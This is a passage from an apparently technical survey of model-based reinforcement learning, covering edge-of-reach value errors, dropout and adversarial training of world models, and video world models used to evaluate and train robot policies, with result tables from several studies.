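where s′ is the next state and π(s′) the action that the policy would take there. Each update corrects the estimate at s and uses the estimate at s′ as part of the target. In a k-step rollout, every state except the last eventually plays the role of s, so its own estimate receives a correction. The last state appears only as s′. This does no harm if other rollouts pass through that state earlier. But some states may lie exactly k steps from the nearest recorded state, and no policy can reach them sooner. Sims and colleagues call these *edge-of-reach* states. Training uses their values as targets and never corrects them.

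Suppose the warehouse robot practises in a perfect model with three-step rollouts that start in the outer aisle. A tile three moves from the aisle is the farthest a rollout can reach. The value network must estimate its value, and might estimate 5 even though no return can exceed 1. The network then learns a value of 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 for the tile before it and about 4.5 for the one before that, so the policy heads for the farthest tile. In a real trial the robot would arrive and find nothing there, but every rollout in the model ends on arrival, so practice never corrects the estimate.

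Training steers the policy towards such errors because it favours actions with high estimates. The updates carry an overestimate at the edge back to earlier states, and because one network produces all the values, the higher values nearby can raise the estimate at the edge again. On Walker2d's medium-expert recordings, the estimates grew past 10 billion when the procedure ran without a penalty.

Inflated rewards in the learned model cannot explain such numbers. With γ = 0.99, a return of 10 billion would take a reward of 100 million at every step. The rewards the policy collected in the learned model averaged 3.96 per step, the same as under the true dynamics. For the two other sets of recordings that Sims and colleagues checked, the averages were 4.89 in the learned model against 5.01 under the true dynamics, and 2.37 against 2.44.

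### The toy environment

Sims and colleagues tested the explanation in an environment they built to be simple enough that they knew which states were at the edge. A point moves on a plane, each action is a displacement added to its current position, and the reward depends on its position. Full episodes last 30 steps, but training used ten-step rollouts starting from random points in a central square. These rollouts used the exact dynamics, so their shorter length was the only difference from ordinary reinforcement learning.

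Performance improved for the first 25 rounds of training. Then the policy began to aim for untried places whose values happened to be too high. After about 160 rounds it was reaching the edge, where it received no corrections, and performance collapsed while the value estimates grew without limit. The final policy ignored the reward and headed for an arbitrary spot at the edge.

Sims and colleagues then repeated the training with the correct values inserted only at the edge-of-reach states. These made up 0.4% of the states that training visited, and correcting their values restored learning completely. Because the experiment changes nothing else, it is strong evidence that incorrect values at these states caused the failure, at least in this environment. The same test is impossible on the robots because nobody knows the correct values.

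### Pessimism about values

The practical version of this correction, called Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL), trains several value networks, usually ten, and uses the lowest of their estimates in every target:

Qₙ(s, a) ← r + γ · minᵢ Qᵢ(s′, π(s′))

The networks start from different random weights. In states where training corrects their value estimates, the estimates come to agree, so using the lowest one makes little difference. At the edge of reach, the estimates still differ widely. If they were ten independent draws from a normal distribution, the lowest would be about 1.5 standard deviations below the average. Using the lowest estimate therefore gives the policy no reason to go to those states. An extra term in the loss keeps the networks from becoming too alike.

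With the true dynamics, RAVL averaged 96.0 over the nine sets of recordings, while the penalty method averaged 38.5. With the learned model, RAVL averaged 93.8 without penalising uncertainty about the dynamics, close to the penalty method's 96.7.

Sims and colleagues argue that the penalties worked because uncertainty about the dynamics grows with distance from the recordings, and edge-of-reach states are also far from the recordings. A penalty for uncertain dynamics would then keep the policy away from those states by accident. MOPO's penalty did correlate with the spread of RAVL's value estimates, but only moderately, with coefficients of 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 on three sets of recordings. This overlap explains part of the penalties' success, but other effects may also contribute.

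Sims and colleagues limit their own conclusion in the same way. The learned models for these benchmarks are so accurate that there is little model error to penalise. Where the dynamics are harder to learn, model error may dominate, and they recommend combining pessimism about values with pessimism about dynamics. Their tests on camera images support this. They used an offline version of Dreamer, trained on five-step rollouts in latent space. Pessimism about values raised its scores strongly on the less varied recordings, but the best results also needed the old penalty on uncertain dynamics.

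The problem should be milder in a Dyna loop. An agent that overrates a distant state will eventually go there, which adds the state to the stored experience that later rollouts start from. This may be one reason MBPO works with one-step rollouts when it can collect new data. Edge-of-reach states might also explain why MACURA's strict threshold, which ended rollouts very early, made learning unstable, but nobody has tested that.

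### Randomising the model

Engineers who write simulators by hand often vary friction, lighting or textures during training so that the policy cannot depend on one version of the simulator. A learned model has no such settings to vary, so Wellmer and Kwok (2021), in *Dropout's Dream Land*, used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units of a neural network. They trained a world model like Ha and Schmidhuber's with 5% of the units switched off, then trained the controller inside it with a new random 10% switched off at every step. Each selection of units acts as a slightly different model, and a generation of controllers could train in more than a million of them.

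The researchers tested the controllers in two games, the fireball task in VizDoom and a car race on a track of fixed length. The table shows average real scores over 1,000 games of VizDoom and 100 races. A random policy scores 210 in VizDoom and −50 in the car race.

| Model used to train the controller | VizDoom | Car race |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world model | 849 | 399 |
| Trained with dropout, none afterwards | not tested | −36 |
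| Average prediction over ten dropout selections | 798 | −56 |
| New dropout selection every episode | 786 | 601 |
| New dropout selection every step | 933 | 625 |
| New selection every step, model trained without dropout | 339 | −43 |
| Small random noise added to the states | not tested | 455 |
| Two separate models, switching between episodes | not tested | 398 |
| Two separate models, switching every step | not tested | −78 |

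Better predictions cannot explain the improvement. Dropout during the model's training left its error on held-out VizDoom recordings unchanged at 0.91 and raised it from 3.10 to 3.57 in the car race. Switching off more units during the controller's training increased the error further, yet scores in the real environment rose until between 10% and 20% of units were disabled. Beyond that, the model probably no longer represented the same task. In the car race, a controller trained in one smoothed model, made by averaging over many selections of disabled units, did as badly as random driving.

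Wellmer and Kwok conclude that variety stops the controller from exploiting the errors of any single model. Their results fit this explanation, but they report only real scores. To confirm it, they would also have to show that the imagined scores were inflated and that dropout lowered them. The two-model results are a poor test of ordinary ensembles, because each model keeps its memory in its own format, and switching every step fed one model's memory into the other. The differences between the main results are too large to be explained by chance in the test games, though another training run might have produced a different controller.

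Ha and Schmidhuber's best temperature setting scored higher on VizDoom, at 1,092, but Wellmer and Kwok could not reproduce the effect of temperature. Unlike temperature, dropout also works for networks that do not output probabilities.

### Training the model where the planner goes

If a planner or policy fails because it reaches states missing from the recorded data, then recording what happens in those states should fix it. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, using agents that plan with a model while they act. The model predicts image features, and the planner looks for actions that bring the predicted features close to those of a goal image.

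The study compared two search methods. The cross-entropy method samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 the model rates best, samples new ones around those and repeats this 30 times. Gradient-based planning starts from one random sequence and improves it in 100 small steps, using the model's derivatives to find the change that most reduces the predicted distance to the goal. Gradient-based planning takes about a tenth of the time.

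One maze experiment compared the predicted distance to the goal with the distance after carrying out the same actions in the real simulator. With gradient-based planning, the predicted distance shrank as the search went on but the real distance did not, so the gap grew. With the cross-entropy method there was practically no gap. Both methods used the same model, so how much planning exploits the model's errors depends on the optimiser as well as on the errors themselves.

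Agrawal and colleagues considered two explanations and built a remedy for each. Gradient steps might lead into states that the recordings do not cover. To correct this, *online world modelling* runs the planner, carries out its actions in the real simulator, adds the resulting trajectories to the data and retrains the model, much like a Dyna loop. Alternatively, the model's derivatives might be misleading even close to the recordings, because training on predictions does nothing to make them smooth. *Adversarial world modelling* addresses this by training on deliberately disturbed inputs:

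minimise the average of max ‖g(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z′‖²

z and a are a recorded latent state and action, z′ is the recorded next state, and g is the model. The maximum is over small disturbances δ_z and δ_a. The method needs no simulator. For each recorded step, it takes one step along the gradient of the prediction error to approximate the disturbance that increases the error most, then trains the model to predict z′ despite that disturbance.

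The next table gives results on six simulated tasks, with 50 attempts per method. The first four rows give success rates in percent. The last two rows, for moving a rope and pushing a heap of small particles, give similarity to the goal on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Gradient planner, original model | After online modelling | After adversarial modelling | Cross-entropy method, original model |
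|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| Maze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Two rooms with a door | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reaching with an arm | 42 | not tested | 76 | 66 |
| Rope | 18 | not tested | 39 | 39 |
| Particles | 74 | not tested | 79 | 80 |

Online modelling helped in only one of the three tasks where the researchers could try it, and it did not shrink the gap between prediction and reality. Adversarial modelling helped in all six tasks and did shrink the gap. It also smoothed plots of the predicted distance to the goal over nearby action sequences and removed many of their false low points, whereas online modelling left the plots almost unchanged. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that more data alone will not make gradient-based planning work.

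The comparison is slightly uneven because the two remedies received different amounts of training. For block pushing, online modelling used 6,000 planned trajectories, and adversarial modelling used the whole dataset of about 20,000. In the maze, online modelling used 500, which was enough for a 20-point gain, and adversarial modelling used 2,000. With 50 attempts, the 16-point gain in block pushing amounts to only eight more successes, so the adversarial results are more convincing as a set than individually.

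Kieto's result seems to conflict with this, because retraining the model on the policy's own games did produce a better policy. The errors were probably of different kinds. Kieto's model had a bias about falling towers that new recordings could correct. A gradient planner can also exploit tiny distortions between recorded points, and these may survive however many points are recorded.

Like dropout, adversarial training in principle teaches the model something slightly false, because the target remains the recorded next state even though a disturbed action would lead to a slightly different one. The planner still benefits as long as the disturbance is small, but when Agrawal and colleagues made the disturbances of the latent state too large, success rates fell sharply.

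Gradient planning may have the greatest advantage when a planner must choose many action values at once. On recordings of people moving, where each action consists of 48 numbers describing a change in body pose, gradient planning after adversarial modelling came closest to the goal pose over the longest horizon. The cross-entropy method came last, behind even gradient planning with the original model.

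### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Cause it targets | What the results show |
|---|---|---|
| Short rollouts | Compounding error | Rollouts of 500 steps prevented learning, so compounding does harm. One-step rollouts kept much of the benefit, so the model was useful even without looking far ahead. |
| Ending rollouts where the ensemble disagrees | Errors in poorly recorded regions | A loose threshold led to exploitation. A very strict one also made learning unstable, so model error was not the only problem. |
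| Penalties for uncertain predictions | Exploitation outside the recordings | Penalties raised scores, but training collapsed with a perfect model, so they had also been hiding a fault in the training procedure. |
| Using the lowest of several value estimates | Uncorrected values at the edge of reach | Training worked with both learned and perfect models. On benchmarks with accurate models, these values did more harm than model error. |
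| Random dropout at every imagined step | Reliance on the errors of one particular model | Real scores rose while predictions got worse, so lower prediction error is not necessary for better transfer. |
| Retraining on the planner's own trajectories | Distribution shift | It helped in one task of three, so missing data explains only part of the failure of gradient planning. |
| Training on disturbed inputs | Misleading gradients | It helped in all six simulated tasks, so a model's response to small changes in its input can matter as much as its coverage of states. |

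## Evidence from robots and video-generating world models

Most of the experiments described so far ran in software, where another trial takes almost no effort, so a reliable world model would save far more work on a physical robot. Many robotics groups now build one by taking a video generator trained on large collections of footage and training it further on robot recordings, with the robot's actions as an extra input. The model then generates the frames that should follow a given movement.

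Such a model can be used to test policies. The policy is usually a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. A test starts from one real image of the scene. The policy outputs a short block of actions, the video model generates the next frames, and the last frame becomes the policy's next observation. *GroundedDream* (Liu, Zhu et al., 2026) uses blocks of 16 actions, or 0.8 seconds, so a 12-second attempt takes 15 rounds. A person or another model then judges from the generated video whether the robot completed the task. The share of successful attempts is the imagined success rate, which is an imagined return with a reward of 1 for success.

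Some studies instead run the policy in the real environment, record its actions and feed them to the video model. This is an easier test than running the policy inside the model, because the policy never reacts to a generated frame. If the model wrongly shows a cup in the gripper, a policy acting inside the model will carry on to the shelf, though the real gripper would be empty. The recorded actions may even reveal the outcome to the model, because a robot that has missed a cup often opens its gripper and reaches again.

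### Agreement with real success rates

In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) tested 18 policies trained on human demonstrations of varying number and quality. The tasks involved putting toys in a bowl, stacking blocks and folding a towel. Each policy made 20 attempts on the real robot and 50 inside the video model, and the two success rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.88. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) also tested policies inside their model, which can run for more than ten minutes at 15 frames per second on one consumer graphics card. For policies from several stages of training on several tasks, performance in the model correlated strongly with success on a real two-armed robot.

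The highest correlation between imagined and real success rates, 0.98, comes from HF-WM, a model that Tu, Wang and colleagues presented in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (October 2026). They took six policies from RoboArena, a public leaderboard based on real-world trials, and replayed the actions from 90 sessions of each in the model. GPT-5 judged the generated videos. The imagined success rates differed from the real ones by 2.4 percentage points on average.

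Let sᵢ be the real success rate of policy i, ŝᵢ its imagined success rate, and m and m̂ the averages of the two over all policies. The Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(sᵢ − m)(ŝᵢ − m̂) / √[Σ(sᵢ − m)² · Σ(ŝᵢ − m̂)²]

The Pearson correlation between real and imagined success rates equals 1 whenever the points lie on a rising straight line, whatever its slope or height. Suppose a video model shows every success correctly but shows half of all failures as successes. Four policies with real success rates of 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% then have imagined rates of 55%, 65%, 75% and 85%. The correlation is 1, although the imagined rates are 30 points too high on average.

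Tu and colleagues also report the *mean maximum rank violation*, which measures how large the ranking mistakes are. When the model puts two policies in the wrong order, the violation is the difference between their real success rates. The measure is the average of every policy's largest violation. If the model in the example swapped its estimates for the two best policies, each would have a violation of 0.2 and the other two would have none, for an average of 0.1. The correlation would fall to 0.8.

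For HF-WM the measure was 0.002, about as low as it can be without being zero. It came from two policies that scored the same in the model, although one had one more success than the other in 90 real sessions. This is a violation of 1/90 for one of the six policies.

These correlations are imprecise. A standard 95% interval runs from about 0.84 to almost 1 for HF-WM's correlation of 0.98 over six policies, and from about 0.69 to 0.95 for PlayWorld's 0.88 over 18 policies. The intervals overlap, so the difference does not show that HF-WM is the better test bench, and HF-WM also had the easier replay test. The choice of policies matters too. Including some that nearly always fail and some that nearly always succeed raises the correlation, because they are easy to tell apart. Noise in the real trials lowers it. With 20 attempts, the measured success rate of a policy that succeeds half the time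 has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so even a perfect model would not have reached a correlation of 1 in the PlayWorld test.

### The bias towards imagined success

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTrue*, counted the errors by type. They ran four policies on three two-armed tasks in a physics simulator. Of the 240 attempts, 96 succeeded and 144 failed. They then replayed the actions in two video models, their own DreamTrue and the earlier Ctrl-World. Human judges, who did not know which model had produced a video, decided whether it showed a success.

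| | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Failures shown as successes (of 144) | 26 | 12 |
| Successes shown as failures (of 96) | 13 | 11 |
| Overall success rate, compared with the simulator | 5.4 points too high | 0.4 points too high |
| Average error over 24 combinations of policy, task and visual setting | 12.9 points | 7.1 points |

DreamTrue's overall rate is almost exact because its two kinds of error nearly cancel. Each of the 24 combinations had only ten attempts, so one wrong verdict moves its success rate by ten percentage points. The true outcomes came from a simulator, so the study does not measure the error on a physical robot.

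Liu and colleagues let policies act inside their models and compared the results with a simulator. Ctrl-World and the "unaligned" model, their name for the video model before their extra training, both overestimated success. They did so most for the weaker versions of a policy, so strong and weak versions looked more alike than they were. For π₀.₅, a widely used policy, the correlation with simulator success was 0.53 for the unaligned model and 0.91 after alignment.

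They also tested a fixed policy on putting a bowl on a plate, from positions either within or outside the range covered by the model's training data. The table gives its success rate over 25 attempts in each case.

| Task and starting position | Simulator | Unaligned model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1, familiar | 68% | 60% | 64% |
| Task 1, shifted | 0% | 36% | 4% |
| Task 2, familiar | 84% | 100% | 92% |
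| Task 2, shifted | 68% | 88% | 76% |

On the first task, the shift made the policy fail every time, yet more than a third of the unaligned model's videos showed a success. The model overestimated success by less on the other shifted task and slightly underestimated it on one familiar task, so it tended to overestimate success, but the bias varied by scene.

The training data probably explain much of it. Robot recordings consist mostly of successful demonstrations, in which the object rises almost every time the gripper closes and lifts. A grasp that misses by a centimetre looks nearly the same, and the closest recordings all end in success, so the model's best guess is that the object rises. Let d be the share of failures that the model shows correctly, and suppose it gets all the successes right. The imagined success rate is then

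ŝ = s + (1 − d)(1 − s)

The model overestimates a policy's success rate by (1 − d)(1 − s), where s is the real success rate and d is the share of real failures that the model also shows as failures. The overestimate is largest for the weakest policies because they fail most often. If d is one half, the model overestimates a policy that succeeds 10% of the time by 45 percentage points and one that succeeds 90% of the time by five. This makes the differences between policies look smaller than they are, as Liu and colleagues observed.

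To test how training data affects a video model, Yin and colleagues trained versions of the same model on six hours of human demonstrations or six hours of *robot play*. In robot play, a vision-language model keeps proposing tasks, such as pushing or stacking an object, and the robot attempts them without supervision, often failing. The two versions had almost the same error on successful grasps (0.084 and 0.082 on LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look). On missed grasps, the error was 0.080 with demonstrations and 0.066 with robot play. The most common fault in videos from the models trained on human data was showing the robot succeed when it had actually failed.

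However, variety alone was not enough. Video models trained on human play, in which a person moved the robot freely, gave success rates that matched the real ones least closely, and they often produced blurry frames. Yin and colleagues suggest that the person's movements differed too much from those of the policies.

The training objective adds to the problem because it usually weights every part of the image equally, and the contact between finger and object covers only a few pixels. Liu and colleagues found that as the usual training continued, pixel error kept falling slowly, but the model's ability to score successful action sequences above failed ones stopped improving early. Tu and colleagues found that task descriptions made the videos follow the actions less closely, presumably because a description such as "pick up the cup" implies success whatever the arm does. They gave every robot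 clip the same neutral sentence instead.

Some of the optimism may come from the classifier that Liu and colleagues used to detect success. It was right on 468 of 500 videos from the simulator, but it labelled 24 of the 224 failures as successes and 8 of the 276 successes as failures. Even with a perfect video model, these errors would have inflated the success rate by 3.2 points.

The three groups chose different ways to correct the bias. Liu and colleagues added recordings of the policy's own attempts, including failures, to the training data. They also trained the video model against a critic, a second network that learns to tell generated sequences from recordings of the same actions. The critic scores several blocks together because a missed grasp may become visible only when the arm lifts.

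Tu et al. and Li et al. altered recorded actions, for example by shifting the gripper's path, instead of using new failure videos. They rewarded the model for generating videos that looked physically possible. In DreamTrue, this cut the share of test videos with an implausible interaction from 48% to 6%. Such a reward can rule out a floating cup, but it cannot teach the model whether a particular off-centre grasp would have held, because holding and slipping both look possible.

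### From ranking policies to training them

A high correlation shows that a model can rank the tested policies, but not that it is safe to optimise against, as a small change to the earlier example illustrates.

Suppose the model shows half of the failures as successes, and these are the ones in which the gripper closes too far to the right of the cup. When the gripper closes too far to the left, the model correctly shows the cup still on the table. The four policies miss equally often on both sides, so the correlation between imagined and real success is still 1. The best policy succeeds 70% of the time and misses on each side 15% of the time, so its imagined success rate is 85%. If it is then trained inside the model, only the misses on the left lower its reward, so training shifts its aim to the right. Once it always closes the gripper too far to the right, its imagined success rate is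 100% and its real one is 0%.

The four original policies did not expose the fault because none of them favoured one side, whereas optimisation selects for behaviour that the model overrates. Adding more policies to the test helps only if some of them fail in the same way as the policy that training later produces. A good correlation is still useful evidence because it rules out models that are inaccurate for ordinary behaviour, and it holds up better if training keeps the policy close to those tested.

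The evaluations of HF-WM, DreamTrue and Interactive World Simulator did not include policies optimised against the model. The 18 policies in the PlayWorld comparison had also learned from demonstrations, though Yin and colleagues trained others inside their model in a separate experiment. Wang and colleagues trained policies on demonstrations that people gave by steering the imagined robot in their simulator, and these policies did about as well on real tasks as policies trained on the same amount of real data. Like the person who tested Dreamer 4's model, the people steering the robot were not searching for the simulator's errors, so the result shows only that the imagined scenes are realistic enough for imitation learning.

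Tu and colleagues came slightly closer to optimisation when they used HF-WM to choose among four proposed action blocks at each step. Success on 90 simulated tasks rose from 27.8% to 30.0%, about the same small gain that a video model gave the robot arm in World-in-World. Choosing the best of four gives little opportunity to exploit a model's errors, so the result is weak evidence about what would happen over thousands of policy updates.

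### Optimised policies on real robots

Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, trained a vision-language-action policy by reinforcement learning inside a video model. The policy made eight imagined attempts of up to 40 steps for each starting image and instruction, GPT-4o marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and the update favoured the actions from successful attempts. The researchers then tested the policy on a real robot arm at a public test station, in five rounds of ten attempts per task. They compared it with the starting policy, which had supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations; that policy after further training to imitate its own imagined successes; and that policy after reinforcement learning in SIMPLER, a hand-built simulator.

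| Real task | Starting policy | Imitating imagined successes | Trained in SIMPLER | Trained in the video model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 30% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 60% | 74% | 62% |
| Put the eggplant in the blue sink | 4% | 10% | 32% | 72% |
| Put the eggplant in the yellow basket | 8% | 17% | 40% | 78% |
| Average | 29% | 29% | 45% | 68% |

The paper's headline gain of up to 18 times over supervised fine-tuning comes from one task, where success rose from 4% to 72%. The ratio makes the gain look more general than it is, because the starting policy almost never succeeded on that task and training in the video model brought no gain on closing the drawer. Average success still rose from 29% to 68%, a large improvement, even though the model's videos contained visible artefacts.

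Policies trained in the video model also succeeded about twice as often on the two eggplant tasks as those trained in SIMPLER, though the SIMPLER policies did better at closing the drawer. The two training setups differed in more than simulator accuracy. The starting policy completed so few tasks in SIMPLER that Sharma and colleagues had to give partial credit there, while rewards in the video model were all or nothing. SIMPLER had the advantage of including replicas of the four test scenes, which were not among the tasks used for training in the video model.

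Sharma and colleagues also found that training could make a policy too specialised. When they trained the policy from an image of the test scene, real success at closing the drawer rose from 62% to 100%, but performance on the other tasks generally fell. Other variants, trained with distracting objects, new instructions or more tasks, raised the success rate in the video model from 74% to between 78% and 81%. The policies were trained in that same model, so some of this improvement may come from exploiting its errors.

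Liu and colleagues show how much the quality of the model matters. They gave a policy ten demonstrations for each of four real tasks, such as grasping a pen and inserting a test tube, and ran it 80 times per task to collect data for the video model. They then trained one copy of the policy in the unaligned model and another in the aligned model, with the same reward model. Over 200 real attempts each, the starting policy succeeded 31% of the time, the copy from the unaligned model 39% and the copy from the aligned model 51%. The 12-point difference between the copies is unlikely to be chance, but the unaligned model's eight-point gain over the starting policy could be. Training in the unaligned model, which overrates weak policies, therefore did not make the policy worse, but it helped much less than training in the aligned model.

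The same study checked whether the policy learned to exploit model errors during training. The researchers replayed the policy's actions from each model in a simulator and scored how well the imagined rewards matched the simulator's, from 0 to 100, averaged over successes and failures. Between the start and the 50th round of training, the agreement rose from 63 to 80 in the unaligned model and from 70 to 86 in the aligned one. It should have fallen if the policy had increasingly earned its rewards from model errors. But the check covers one task and one random seed, and the score does not show whether the remaining errors were mostly false successes.

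In the PlayWorld experiments, a policy did exploit errors in its world model. Yin and colleagues started from a policy trained on fewer than ten demonstrations and trained it further by reinforcement learning in each of two video models, one trained on robot play and the other on human demonstrations. With the robot-play model, real-world success improved by up to 65%, and the policy learned recovery movements such as scooping up an object. With the demonstration model, training became unstable as the policy tried to "hack" failures that the model did not identify correctly, and real-world success fell. The training method was the same, so the likely cause is the demonstration model's bias towards imagining success. The experiment covered only two tasks.

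All these methods restrict how much the policy can change. Yin and colleagues froze the original policy and trained only a small network to choose the random noise that the policy turns into actions, so the result stays within what the original could already do. Kieto's anchor and Dreamer 4's penalty serve a similar purpose. Liu and colleagues, like Sharma and colleagues, limited how much any one update can improve the training objective by changing an action's probability.

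Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, restrict the rollouts instead. Each one starts from a recorded real state and runs for at most two blocks of actions, because errors in generated video accumulate. Two blocks are too few to reach the end of a task, so a value function V, which the researchers trained on failed attempts as well as successful ones, estimates from an image how close the robot is to success. The advantage of a block of H actions is

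A = (1/H)[V(ôₜ₊₁) + … + V(ôₜ₊ₕ)] − V(oₜ)

where oₜ is the current image and ôₜ₊₁ to ôₜ₊ₕ are the generated ones. The policy then learns to reproduce each block of actions when it also receives a label showing how large that block's advantage was. To act well, it receives the label for the highest advantage. Bad imagined actions therefore remain in the training data as examples of what a low label means.

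On real robots, RISE beat earlier reinforcement-learning methods by 35 percentage points at sorting bricks from a moving conveyor, 45 at packing a backpack and 35 at closing a box. The experiments compared complete training systems, so they do not isolate the effect of the short rollouts.

### A quadrotor in a changed corridor

The robot-arm studies mostly tested policies in scenes close to those in the training data. In *Flying on Imagination*, Zanatta, Malczyk and Alexis (2026) varied the training scenes of a small drone. Their world model, DreamerV3, predicted depth images and learned in a hand-built simulator, so the policy also faced the sim-to-real gap. The drone always trained to fly to a target in a room with five obstacles, and only the way the obstacles were placed differed between training conditions. The table gives the success rate over 200 simulated flights, first in rooms like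 those used in training and then in unfamiliar rooms with ten obstacles. The last column gives the result for the real drone in a corridor with a different shape and different obstacles.

| Obstacle layouts in training | Rooms as in training | Unfamiliar rooms | Changed real corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed layout | 99.5% | 54.5% | Failed |
| Five fixed layouts | 88.5% | 55.5% | Succeeded |
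| Varying, evenly spread | 92.5% | 72.0% | Succeeded |
| Varying, fully random | 88.0% | 67.0% | Succeeded |

All four policies succeeded in a real setting that resembled the simulated room, so the move to hardware alone did not cause the failure. The policy that failed in the changed corridor had the best score in its training layout, where it could rely on the obstacles always being in the same place. Training on five layouts was enough to avoid the failure on hardware, but the five-layout policy did no better than the single-layout one in unfamiliar simulated rooms. The simulated test therefore did not predict which of the two would fly the real corridor.

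Zanatta and colleagues also cut off the drone's sensors for five seconds at a time and let it fly on the model's predictions. The drone completed a 24.7-metre flight, covering 76% of the distance with its sensors cut off. The predictions got worse during each cutoff and recovered when the sensors came back.
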